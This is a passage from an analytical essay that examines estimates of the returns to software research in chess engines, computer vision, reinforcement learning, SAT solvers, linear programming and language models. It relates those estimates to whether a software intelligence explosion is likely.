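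| Comparison at the long time control | Measured speed factor | Elo difference | Factor from the formula | Rescaled *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish in 2023, with and without efficient updating of its network | 1.85 | 68 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| An older version with eight times the thinking time | 8 | 218 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | about 16 | 164 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

In each case the formula underestimates the efficiency gain. The comparison of Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 is the most direct, because it shows how much extra time the old version needs to match the new one, which is what *A* is supposed to measure. With eight times as much time, Stockfish 14 was still 46 Elo behind, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much to draw level. At the short time control it needed about 6 times as much, almost twice what the formula gives for the Elo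 difference in that match.

Extra speed has added fewer Elo points as the engine has improved. In a tournament with only five seconds per player, 20% more time added 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 but about 25 to Stockfish 15. Draws are part of the reason. Two very strong engines draw most games from balanced openings, which keeps their ratings close even when one is much faster. The 164 Elo gap between Stockfish 14 and 17 came from a set of openings in which about 15% of game pairs ended level. With another set, 62% ended level and the gap was only 72 Elo. The formula would give efficiency gains of 3.1 and 1.7 from those two matches, although the programs were the same.

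A constant that fits recent versions exaggerates the gains of older ones, for which speed was worth more Elo, so it does not follow that *r* is 2. A careful correction would raise recent growth more than early growth. This matters for the exponents because the estimate of β rests on progress having slowed as efficiency rose. Stockfish 17 appeared a little over three years after Stockfish 14. A 16-fold gain over that time is 0.87 log points a year, and a sixfold gain is 0.56. Neither is below the historical average of 0.55, although Elo gains roughly halved. If efficiency growth did not slow, a refitted β would probably be lower and *r* higher, quite possibly above 1.

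Nobody seems to have published such a refit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) compares published estimates of *r* and lists only one for chess, from Erdil and colleagues. The newer estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* are for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli uses the standard error to give the chess estimate a range of 0.53 to 1.12. This range accounts for random error in the fit but not for error in the conversion from Elo, which could be larger.

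### What chess can show about AI research

Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than its estimates for other software, whose medians are all above 1, because chess has the best data. It concludes that if AI research is anything like chess engine research, the result is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks the same estimates by how closely each field resembles frontier AI and prefers computer vision, where the median is 1.4. The problem with Elo makes data quality a weaker reason to prefer chess, at least for judging whether the value is above or below 1.

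*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the study the most detailed so far on the returns to software research, quotes the chess value, and concludes that self-accelerating software progress remains plausible. Epoch AI's own model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), assumes returns of about 1.25, citing the study's results for several domains including chess. The chess value alone would have put this default below the threshold.

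Over a limited period, progress with returns of 0.825 would slow so gradually that an observer would have trouble telling it from the steady exponential growth expected at the threshold of 1. With the fitted exponents, each doubling of efficiency in the simple model of fully automated research takes 1.06 times as long as the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, a doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as at the start.

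Chess has an advantage over most of the evidence about AI itself because playing time is close to the inference efficiency that the simple model requires. Estimates for AI research mostly use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are. Since 2020, however, the engine has also depended on trained networks, and its measured efficiency does not include the computation used to train them.

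Stockfish's testing also illustrates Epoch AI's caveat that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Fishtest games run on a fixed clock. A version that is twice as efficient plays better in its 60 seconds, but the game takes as long as before, so a volunteer's computer completes no more tests per day. AI systems could propose all the changes to Stockfish, and far more of them, without making the games any shorter. With a fixed number of computers and the same testing rules, the number of tests completed per day would soon stop growing. Research input as Erdil and colleagues measured it would then be constant, and by the Jones equation progress would slow even if *r* were 2.

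## Computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming

The Stockfish record contains 255 efficiency values, but for most other software, researchers have published only an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues took such averages for four fields, combined each with a count of the people publishing in the field, and estimated *r* by Bayesian updating. All four median estimates are above 1, ranging from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for SAT solvers. The estimates depend heavily on how other researchers measured efficiency. For vision, reinforcement learning and SAT solvers, another defensible measurement would change the estimate by a factor of about two.

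### Computer vision

Computer vision software interprets images. Its best-known test in the 2010s was ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers have used ImageNet to track training efficiency.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained the later networks from scratch, mostly with public code. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation.

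The measured gain is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the later networks' learning-rate schedules, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred networks. In their model, accuracy depends on the amount of training data and on "effective compute", whose logarithm is

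$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

Both a later publication date and a larger training run raise *C*, so the model gives the amount of extra computation equivalent to a year of progress. Efficiency doubles every ln 2 × α<sub>compute</sub>/α<sub>year</sub> years. With the estimated values of 0.154 and 0.159, the doubling time is 8 months. Averaging over resampled data sets gave 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Erdil and colleagues use 9 months.

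The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for their faster rate. One is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which gave those networks the benefit of later improvements. The other is that Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which is low. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the computation needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halves every 0.7 months, because early methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computation. But at AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the model still gives a halving time of less than 8 months, so the low target explains little of the gap.

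Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early networks to estimate anything more complicated. Their result therefore doesn't show whether progress slowed as efficiency rose, which one would need to know to estimate β.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers often test reinforcement learning on video games, where the points serve as rewards. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, learned each Atari game from 200 million video frames. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to find how many frames per game later algorithms needed to match DQN's median score over 57 games. The best algorithm's sample efficiency doubled every 11 months.

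The doubling time depends on which algorithm's score is used as the baseline, and was 10, 15 and 18 months for three somewhat later algorithms. In simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, efficiency doubled every 11 months on average when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and every 5 months when it worked from images.

The Atari trend also covers a short period. The best result on all 57 games dated from 2018, and Dorner found no improvement on it in 2020. The most ambitious projects increased their training data 450-fold, to 90 billion frames per game, so not everyone was trying to save frames. Some of the savings may also have required extra computation, since researchers can get more out of each frame by using a larger network or by training on the same frame several times.

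### SAT solvers

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, so the solver has to rule out most of them without trying them. From the late 1990s, the leading solvers did this partly by working out which choices had led to a contradiction and avoiding that combination afterwards.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared this progress with progress in hardware. The researchers ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

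| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 solved by the old solvers on the new computer. If we count every problem solved by at least one of the three solvers in each group, the two groups tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have had "at least as much impact" as hardware.

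Fichte and colleagues do not calculate a speed-up, but we can use their contest to compare growth in *A* with growth in computer speed. If an old solver needs a computer 50 times as fast to match a new one, efficiency has risen 50-fold. The tie at 124 therefore means that efficiency rose by about the same factor as computer speed between 1999 and 2019, and the averages suggest it rose slightly more. To convert this into a growth rate, we would need to know how much faster the new computer was at this kind of work, which they did not measure.

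To fill the gap, Erdil and colleagues quote the conclusion about impact from the study's abstract and combine it with Moore's law, the classical two-year doubling time for hardware. This gives a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, or a factor of about 1,000 over 20 years. The two-year figure comes from computer chips, not from timing SAT solvers.

The table also shows that the gain from new software depended on the hardware. Switching to new solvers increased the number of problems solved by 41 on the old computer and by 111 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some of the new solvers to modern machines. The measured gains also depend on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because a modern solver could solve almost every problem in it in under a second, and they avoided recent competition problems that were too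 large for the old computer. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency has doubled much faster than every two years on some problems and much more slowly on others.

### Linear programming

The goal of a typical linear program is to find the cheapest delivery plan that meets a set of linear constraints. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, timed old and new commercial solvers on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. On the 56 problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were on average nine times as fast. Erdil and colleagues convert this to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

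Of the four efficiency figures, this is the most direct measurement of running time, but it still depends on how the programs were compared. Koch and colleagues left out problems that the old programs solved in under ten seconds, and they expect this to favour the new programs. The new programs could also use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. The figure is also out of date. No leading solver used graphics processors in 2020, but according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), solvers now use them increasingly effectively for linear programs.

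The same companies' programs also handle mixed-integer problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks in a delivery plan. Koch and colleagues found a 50-fold gain on these problems, or a doubling every 3.5 years. That figure leaves out 149 of the 240 problems in the newest collection, because none of the old programs could solve them within a day. Counting each unsolved problem as taking exactly the time allowed gives a gain on that collection of 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Hernandez and Brown report a much shorter doubling time of 13 months for mixed-integer problems over an earlier period of 21 years. Their figure comes from an analysis by Robert Bixby, the chief executive of a company that sells such a solver, and they point out that he had an incentive to show large gains.

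Koch and colleagues also measured hardware improvement by running one old solver on 33 linear programs, first on a Pentium III computer and then on a 2019 processor. The newer machine was 21 times as fast on average, and between 16 and 47 times as fast on individual problems. A second test with a different algorithm gave a factor of 20. Moore's law would imply a factor of about 1,000 over two decades.

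### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the authors who published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They defined the subjects by OpenAlex's "concepts", which are labels attached to papers. They used the concept "boolean satisfiability problem" for SAT solvers, and the concepts "linear programming" and "reinforcement learning" for the subjects of the same names. For computer vision, they required a paper to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels.

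Dividing each field's efficiency growth by the growth-rate ratio that Erdil and colleagues report gives the growth rate of that field's author count. The growth rates in this table are in log points per year.

| Field | Efficiency growth | Author growth | Growth-rate ratio | Median *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
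| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 0.083 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 0.073 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Computer vision algorithms became more efficient almost three times as fast as SAT solvers did, but the *r* for vision is less than half as large because its number of authors grew nearly eight times as fast. That number grew by 0.64 log points a year, so it almost doubled every year and increased by a factor of nearly 600 between 2012 and 2022.

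Much of this growth comes from how the category is defined. Few papers were about deep learning in 2012, so a count limited to deep learning starts from a very low base. Many people already worked on computer vision with other methods, and some presumably switched to deep learning later. They enter the count as new researchers when they switch, although the field has gained nobody. A count of all computer vision authors would have grown more slowly. If it had grown by 0.30 log points a year, to take an arbitrary example, the growth-rate ratio for vision would be 3.1.

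For SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues counted authors across an entire established subject, including theorists and people who only apply the software. These counts grew by only 7% to 9% a year. It is hard to say whether the number of people who build solvers grew faster or slower, so the large gap between SAT solvers and computer vision may owe as much to the category boundaries as to any difference in the returns to research.

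A further problem with linear programming is that companies write the best solvers and need not publish their methods. Koch and colleagues could not determine which new features the companies had added. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several recent entrants, including Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, and notes that some of the new solvers already rank among the best in public benchmarks. Measuring effort by counting authors misses developers who publish nothing, and it has the general weaknesses of publication data.

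According to OpenAlex's help page *Concepts (deprecated)*, a machine-learning classifier assigned the labels, with uneven accuracy for the more specialised concepts. OpenAlex replaced them with a different system in 2024. Misclassification biases a growth rate only if the percentage error in the count changes over time, for example because the classifier recognises recent papers on a subject more reliably than older ones.

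Erdil and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to the choice of input measure, and that they have too little data to choose between measures in a more principled way.

### Updating on one growth rate

The Bayesian calculation starts with a prior for each constant in the noisy Jones equation. For both β and λ, Erdil and colleagues chose the half-Cauchy distribution, whose density for positive *x* is

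$$p(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)}$$

Half of its probability lies below 1, but large values remain possible, with 5% of the probability above 12.7. Since *r* is λ divided by β, the two priors together imply a prior for *r*:

$$p(r) = \frac{4}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}$$

The prior for *r* has a median of 1, so *r* starts out as likely to be above the threshold of 1 as below it. The top of the prior's central 90% range (37.5) is 1,400 times the bottom (0.027). After the update, the top is only 3 times the bottom for vision and 13 times for linear programming.

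One growth rate can have such a large effect only because of the prior for θ. This constant sets the overall pace of progress, so if all its values were equally likely, almost any *r* would be compatible with any growth rate. Erdil and colleagues scaled the prior so that a field typically starts in balanced growth, with efficiency growing at *r* times the rate of research input. They did so because efficiency and input both grow exponentially in many fields.

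With this prior, an *r* of 10 for computer vision would typically mean that efficiency initially grew by 6.4 log points a year, and an *r* of 0.1 would mean 0.064. The observed rate was 0.92, which makes both values very unlikely. The prior therefore pulls the estimate of *r* towards the growth-rate ratio, and the median is within 5% of that ratio for vision and reinforcement learning. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this scaling matters a great deal. When progress is slower than the baseline, part of the shortfall tends to appear as a low *r*.

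For Stockfish, which was far from balanced growth, the growth-rate ratio was almost three times the fitted value. If the ratios in the other four fields are too high by the same factor, *r* is about 0.5 for vision, 0.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.4 for SAT solvers and 0.5 for linear programming. The value for vision would then lie well outside its 90% range.

The error may be smaller for vision. A field approaches balanced growth faster when its research input grows faster, and the vision author count grew nearly 600-fold in the period covered, compared with four- to sixfold in the other fields. This probably explains why vision has the narrowest range. But much of the growth in the author count may come from relabelling. If so, research input grew more slowly than the count suggests, and there is less reason to expect a smaller error.

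The prior for λ also puts a lot of weight on high values, with a 50% chance that λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The posterior medians are between 1.26 and 2.14, while the chess data gave 0.39. Duplicated work would keep λ below 1. A prior that ruled out values above 1 would probably widen the ranges for *r*, because a field with a small λ can stay away from balanced growth for longer.

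The ranges also leave out errors in the efficiency measurements, because the calculation treats each growth rate as exact. For vision, the 95% doubling-time interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months corresponds to growth-rate ratios from 3.7 down to 0.5, a wider range than the published one for *r*. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months would give a ratio of 0.82, below the threshold. For reinforcement learning, the four Atari baselines give ratios from 1.0 to 1.8, and the image-based control tasks give 3.7.

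Epoch AI describes none of the four results as significantly above 1, which is right for all but SAT solvers. More than 95% of the posterior probability for SAT solvers lies above 1, so this estimate looks like the strongest evidence in the group that returns to software research can exceed 1, although it also has the weakest efficiency figure.

### The SAT estimate by hand

A doubling of SAT solver efficiency every two years is equivalent to growth of ln 2 / 2, or 0.35 log points a year. Dividing this by author growth of 0.083 gives a growth-rate ratio of 4.2. Starting from this ratio, the Bayesian calculation gives a median of 3.5.

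The efficiency figure is based on the assumption that computers became about 1,000 times as fast at running SAT solvers in 20 years. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware speedup of about 20 times for linear programming solvers over roughly the same years. If that speedup also applies to SAT solvers, and efficiency rose as much as hardware speed, efficiency grew by (ln 20)/20, or 0.15 log points a year. The ratio then falls from 4.2 to 1.8.

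The true hardware factor for the SAT contest may be somewhat higher, because its old computer had a slower processor than the one Koch and colleagues used. But it would have to be far higher to change the ratio much, since a factor of 40 still gives 2.2. In the other direction, "at least as much impact" is a lower bound, so efficiency may have grown faster than hardware speed.

The author count is the other uncertain number. The table shows the ratio if relevant research effort grew at about half the rate in the data, at that rate, or at almost twice that rate. The low and high rates are hypothetical.

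| | Input growth 0.04 | Input growth 0.083 | Input growth 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gain of 1,000 (Moore's law) | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Hardware gain of 20 (as measured for linear programming) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

An error in either number alone leaves the ratio above 1, but the ratio is exactly 1 if hardware gained only 20-fold and research effort grew by 0.15 log points a year. The ratio also assumes balanced growth, so *r* could be lower still if solvers had many easy improvements available in the late 1990s. This is plausible because the technique of recording dead ends was new then. An *r* of about 2 seems to fit the SAT evidence better than 3.5, though the margin of error is wide in both directions.

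### Why nobody can check the fit

A single growth rate for each of these four fields cannot test the model, because the adjustable constants can always match it exactly, even if researchers make no difference. For example, with λ and β at zero and θ at 0.92, the model reproduces the growth of vision efficiency regardless of how many people work in the field. The chess data provided some evidence against such a model, but the American productivity data did not. The half-Cauchy prior allows only positive values of λ, so the calculation assumes that more authors mean faster progress.

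A second growth rate is easiest to find for linear programming. Koch and colleagues cite Bixby's earlier conclusion that algorithms for linear programs became about 1,000 times as fast between 1987 and 2001. Progress therefore slowed from 0.49 log points a year to 0.11 in the following two decades, less than a quarter of its earlier pace. The two figures come from different problems and sets of programs, and the first is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a slowdown this large is probably real.

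Suppose that the number of authors grew by 0.073 log points a year throughout. The solution of the Jones equation then links β to λ through the two speed-ups, 1,000-fold after 14 years and 9,000-fold after 34:

$$\frac{9000^{\beta}-1}{1000^{\beta}-1} = \frac{e^{34 \times 0.073\lambda}-1}{e^{14 \times 0.073\lambda}-1}$$

If λ is 1, β is 0.83 and *r* is 1.2. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.59 and *r* is 0.85. Both values of *r* are below the growth-rate ratio of 1.5, as expected in a field that is slowing down. Whether *r* is above the threshold depends on λ. Estimating λ would require at least a third growth rate, and testing the model would require a fourth.

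## Measuring how fast language model algorithms improve

For chess engines and linear programming, researchers could run old and new programs on the same computer. Nobody can do this for a decade of language models, because matching a current model with 2012 methods would take far more computation than anyone has. Researchers therefore infer algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much models have improved, estimating how much of this came from larger training runs, and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Their results range from 9% a year to about 60-fold a year, mainly because the studies measure different things.

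Economists estimate total factor productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *T* is the computation used in training and *C* is an index of capabilities that would rise in proportion to *T* if algorithms never changed. If *C* rises 12-fold while *T* rises fourfold, *A* has tripled. *A* includes the effect of every improvement other than more computation, such as better network designs, training procedures and data, as well as any error in the figures for *T*.

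Most of the evidence concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers usually compare training efficiency at a fixed loss.

### Regression across published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted the regression that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for computer vision. Their data cover 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they recorded the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. In their preferred version, these are related by

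$$L = \frac{a}{N^{p}}\,e^{-u(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}\,e^{-v(Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the publication date and *Y*<sub>0</sub> a reference date. The regression estimates the other constants. The exponential factors shrink both terms over time, even if *N* and *D* stay the same. A year of progress reduces the first term as much as multiplying *N* by e<sup>u/p</sup> would, and the second as much as multiplying *D* by e<sup>v/q</sup>. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying training computation by e<sup>u/p + v/q</sup>.

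By this measure, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). Training efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), or 0.99 log points. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the regression, and the ten best together give a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The main weakness is that newer methods and larger training runs arrived together, so the data contain little direct evidence of how old designs would perform in large runs. When Ho and colleagues left out all models based on the transformer, the network design that has dominated the field since 2017, the central estimate hardly moved, but the interval around it widened enough to include the possibility that algorithms had got worse. They extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warned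 that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between scale and measured efficiency may reduce the estimated total by about a factor of ten. Dividing the total of 22,000 by ten lowers the annual growth rate, in log points, by only about a quarter.

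The regression also assumes a constant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in that rate at various dates and found a pronounced difference only for a change at the start of 2017. They do not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. As with computer vision, the result therefore gives almost no information about β.

Ho and colleagues also assume that a year of progress multiplies effective computation by the same factor for small and large models. They fitted other versions without this restriction, in which the exponents *p* and *q* could vary. These predicted the data nearly as well, so we cannot tell from the published record whether new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.

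### Retraining old designs

Gundlach and colleagues investigated this by starting with a small modern transformer, putting back older components one at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the newer components had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the transformer itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data and two other improvements they did not test brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

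They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see how the gap changes with scale. Each network's loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9, which no amount of computation can remove. The part above the floor fell in proportion to computation to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with computation *T*, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to

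$$T^{\,0.093/0.067} = T^{\,1.39}$$

The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts. It grows in proportion to *T*<sup>0.39</sup>, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 2.4. Progress whose benefit grows with the amount of training computation is called scale-dependent.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Following the old rule wasted little computation in small training runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

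Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all of this to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

| Source of improvement, 2012 to 2023 | Gain in training efficiency | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements combined | 2.6-fold | No |
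| Total | 3,360-fold | |

The total corresponds to 2.1-fold a year, or 0.74 log points. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Without them, efficiency grew by only 9% a year. (An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, of which 2,700-fold was scale-dependent. Tadepalli uses those figures, but they leave the same 2.6-fold for everything else.)

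Gundlach and colleagues say that their total gain of 3,360-fold falls short of the regression's 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. But their total starts in 2012, while the regression's starts in 2014. Halving every 8.4 months for eleven years would give a gain of about 54,000-fold, so the gap is closer to a factor of 16.

The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters and used roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the fitted loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations stays the same, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold per year, which overlaps with the regression's interval. The study therefore supports the claim that the gains depend on scale better than it supports any particular total.

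Even the difference in exponents could partly reflect how well researchers know each design. They spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The estimate for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token, may instead be too low. Gundlach and colleagues took a twofold gain from earlier studies. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, objects that many such studies understate the benefit because they do not give each design the amount of training text that suits it best. A larger gain would increase the part of progress that does not depend on scale.

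### Why one efficiency number can mislead

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that is equivalent to having twice as much computation in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 1,000 times as much in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Its efficiency gain can therefore only be stated for a run of a specified size.

The growth rate of efficiency also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using the same algorithm but more computation each time. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

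Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this does to an estimate of *A*. Suppose that capabilities follow

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms now help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, *C* is 100. A researcher who assumes *C* = *A* × *T* divides 100 by 10 and concludes that efficiency is 10. If training computation then quadruples to 40, *C* rises to 1,600 and measured efficiency quadruples to 40, even though no one has discovered a better algorithm. Conversely, if research raises *A* from 100 to 1,000 while *T* stays at 10, capabilities do not change.

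Real progress is less extreme, but the transformer shows some of the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and at least 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Much of the gain since 2017 therefore came from larger budgets, which made an existing invention more useful. Crediting the whole gain to researchers working in those years makes the estimate of *r* too high. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware would be fixed by definition, so this source of progress would be much weaker.

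Cunningham and colleagues also reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs *because* their budgets were growing, an example of what economists call directed technical change. The laboratories had little reason to look for algorithms that would help only at budgets they did not yet have, and they could not have tested them. If computation stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing research, might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

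Cunningham and colleagues' own illustration gives the reply some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Growing budgets cannot inflate this figure because the target is fixed, and the comparison begins after the switch to transformers. The figure also includes gains after 2023, where Gundlach and colleagues' study stops, and may include better data, which their experiments held constant. Progress at small scale may therefore be much faster than 9% a year when people pursue it.

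Fixed computation would still make it harder to discover algorithms with large benefits at large scale. Such an algorithm can look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the existing method, so researchers who can run only small tests might discard it.

### How much comes from better data

A model trained on clear, informative text can reach a given loss with less computation than one trained on spam and duplicates. The regression counts this reduction as algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. The retraining experiments exclude any gains from better data because every network learned from the same collection of web text. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two totals.

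Estimates of the missing part vary. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of training datasets by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. Li and colleagues claim a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets because it depends on the text the model has to predict, so they relied on other tests of performance. Better data might also change the exponents, in which case its value would grow with scale too.

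Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues list this argument among the reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. They suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas developers can keep producing data for the later stages of training, and AI systems could help. Chan and colleagues, who count better data as a software advance, expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check automatically, but in fields such as biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

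The origin of the data matters for an estimate of *r*. If a laboratory pays thousands of experts to write examples, the resulting improvement should count toward *A* only if the experts' work counts as research input. Otherwise researchers get credit for progress that the laboratory bought from the experts. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much laboratories spend on data, so nobody outside the laboratories can make this correction reliably.

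### Prices at a fixed score

To measure inference efficiency, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the prices that companies charge for running models. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a test, which gives the cost of taking the whole test. They then fitted

$$\log(\text{cost}) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + b_2\,t$$

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *b*<sub>2</sub> measures how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. The largest data set covers April 2024 to November 2025 and has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

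Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of this came from cheaper hardware and part from companies accepting lower profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

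Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell much faster, from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. They compared prices per token and included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per question.

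Rates of improvement estimated from prices also vary with the level of performance. Before any adjustment for hardware or competition, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

A more serious problem is that developers can make inference cheaper by using more computation in training. They can train a small model for much longer than is efficient, or teach it to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that such methods save one order of magnitude of inference computation for every one to two orders of magnitude of extra training computation. A 3.2-fold saving is half an order of magnitude, so it would take between three and ten times as much training computation each year. The training computation of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year.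 If the training of small models grew at a similar pace, this substitution could explain most or all of the measured decline. It probably explains less than that, since model design also improved over the same period, but the price data cannot separate the two effects.

### Training efficiency or inference efficiency

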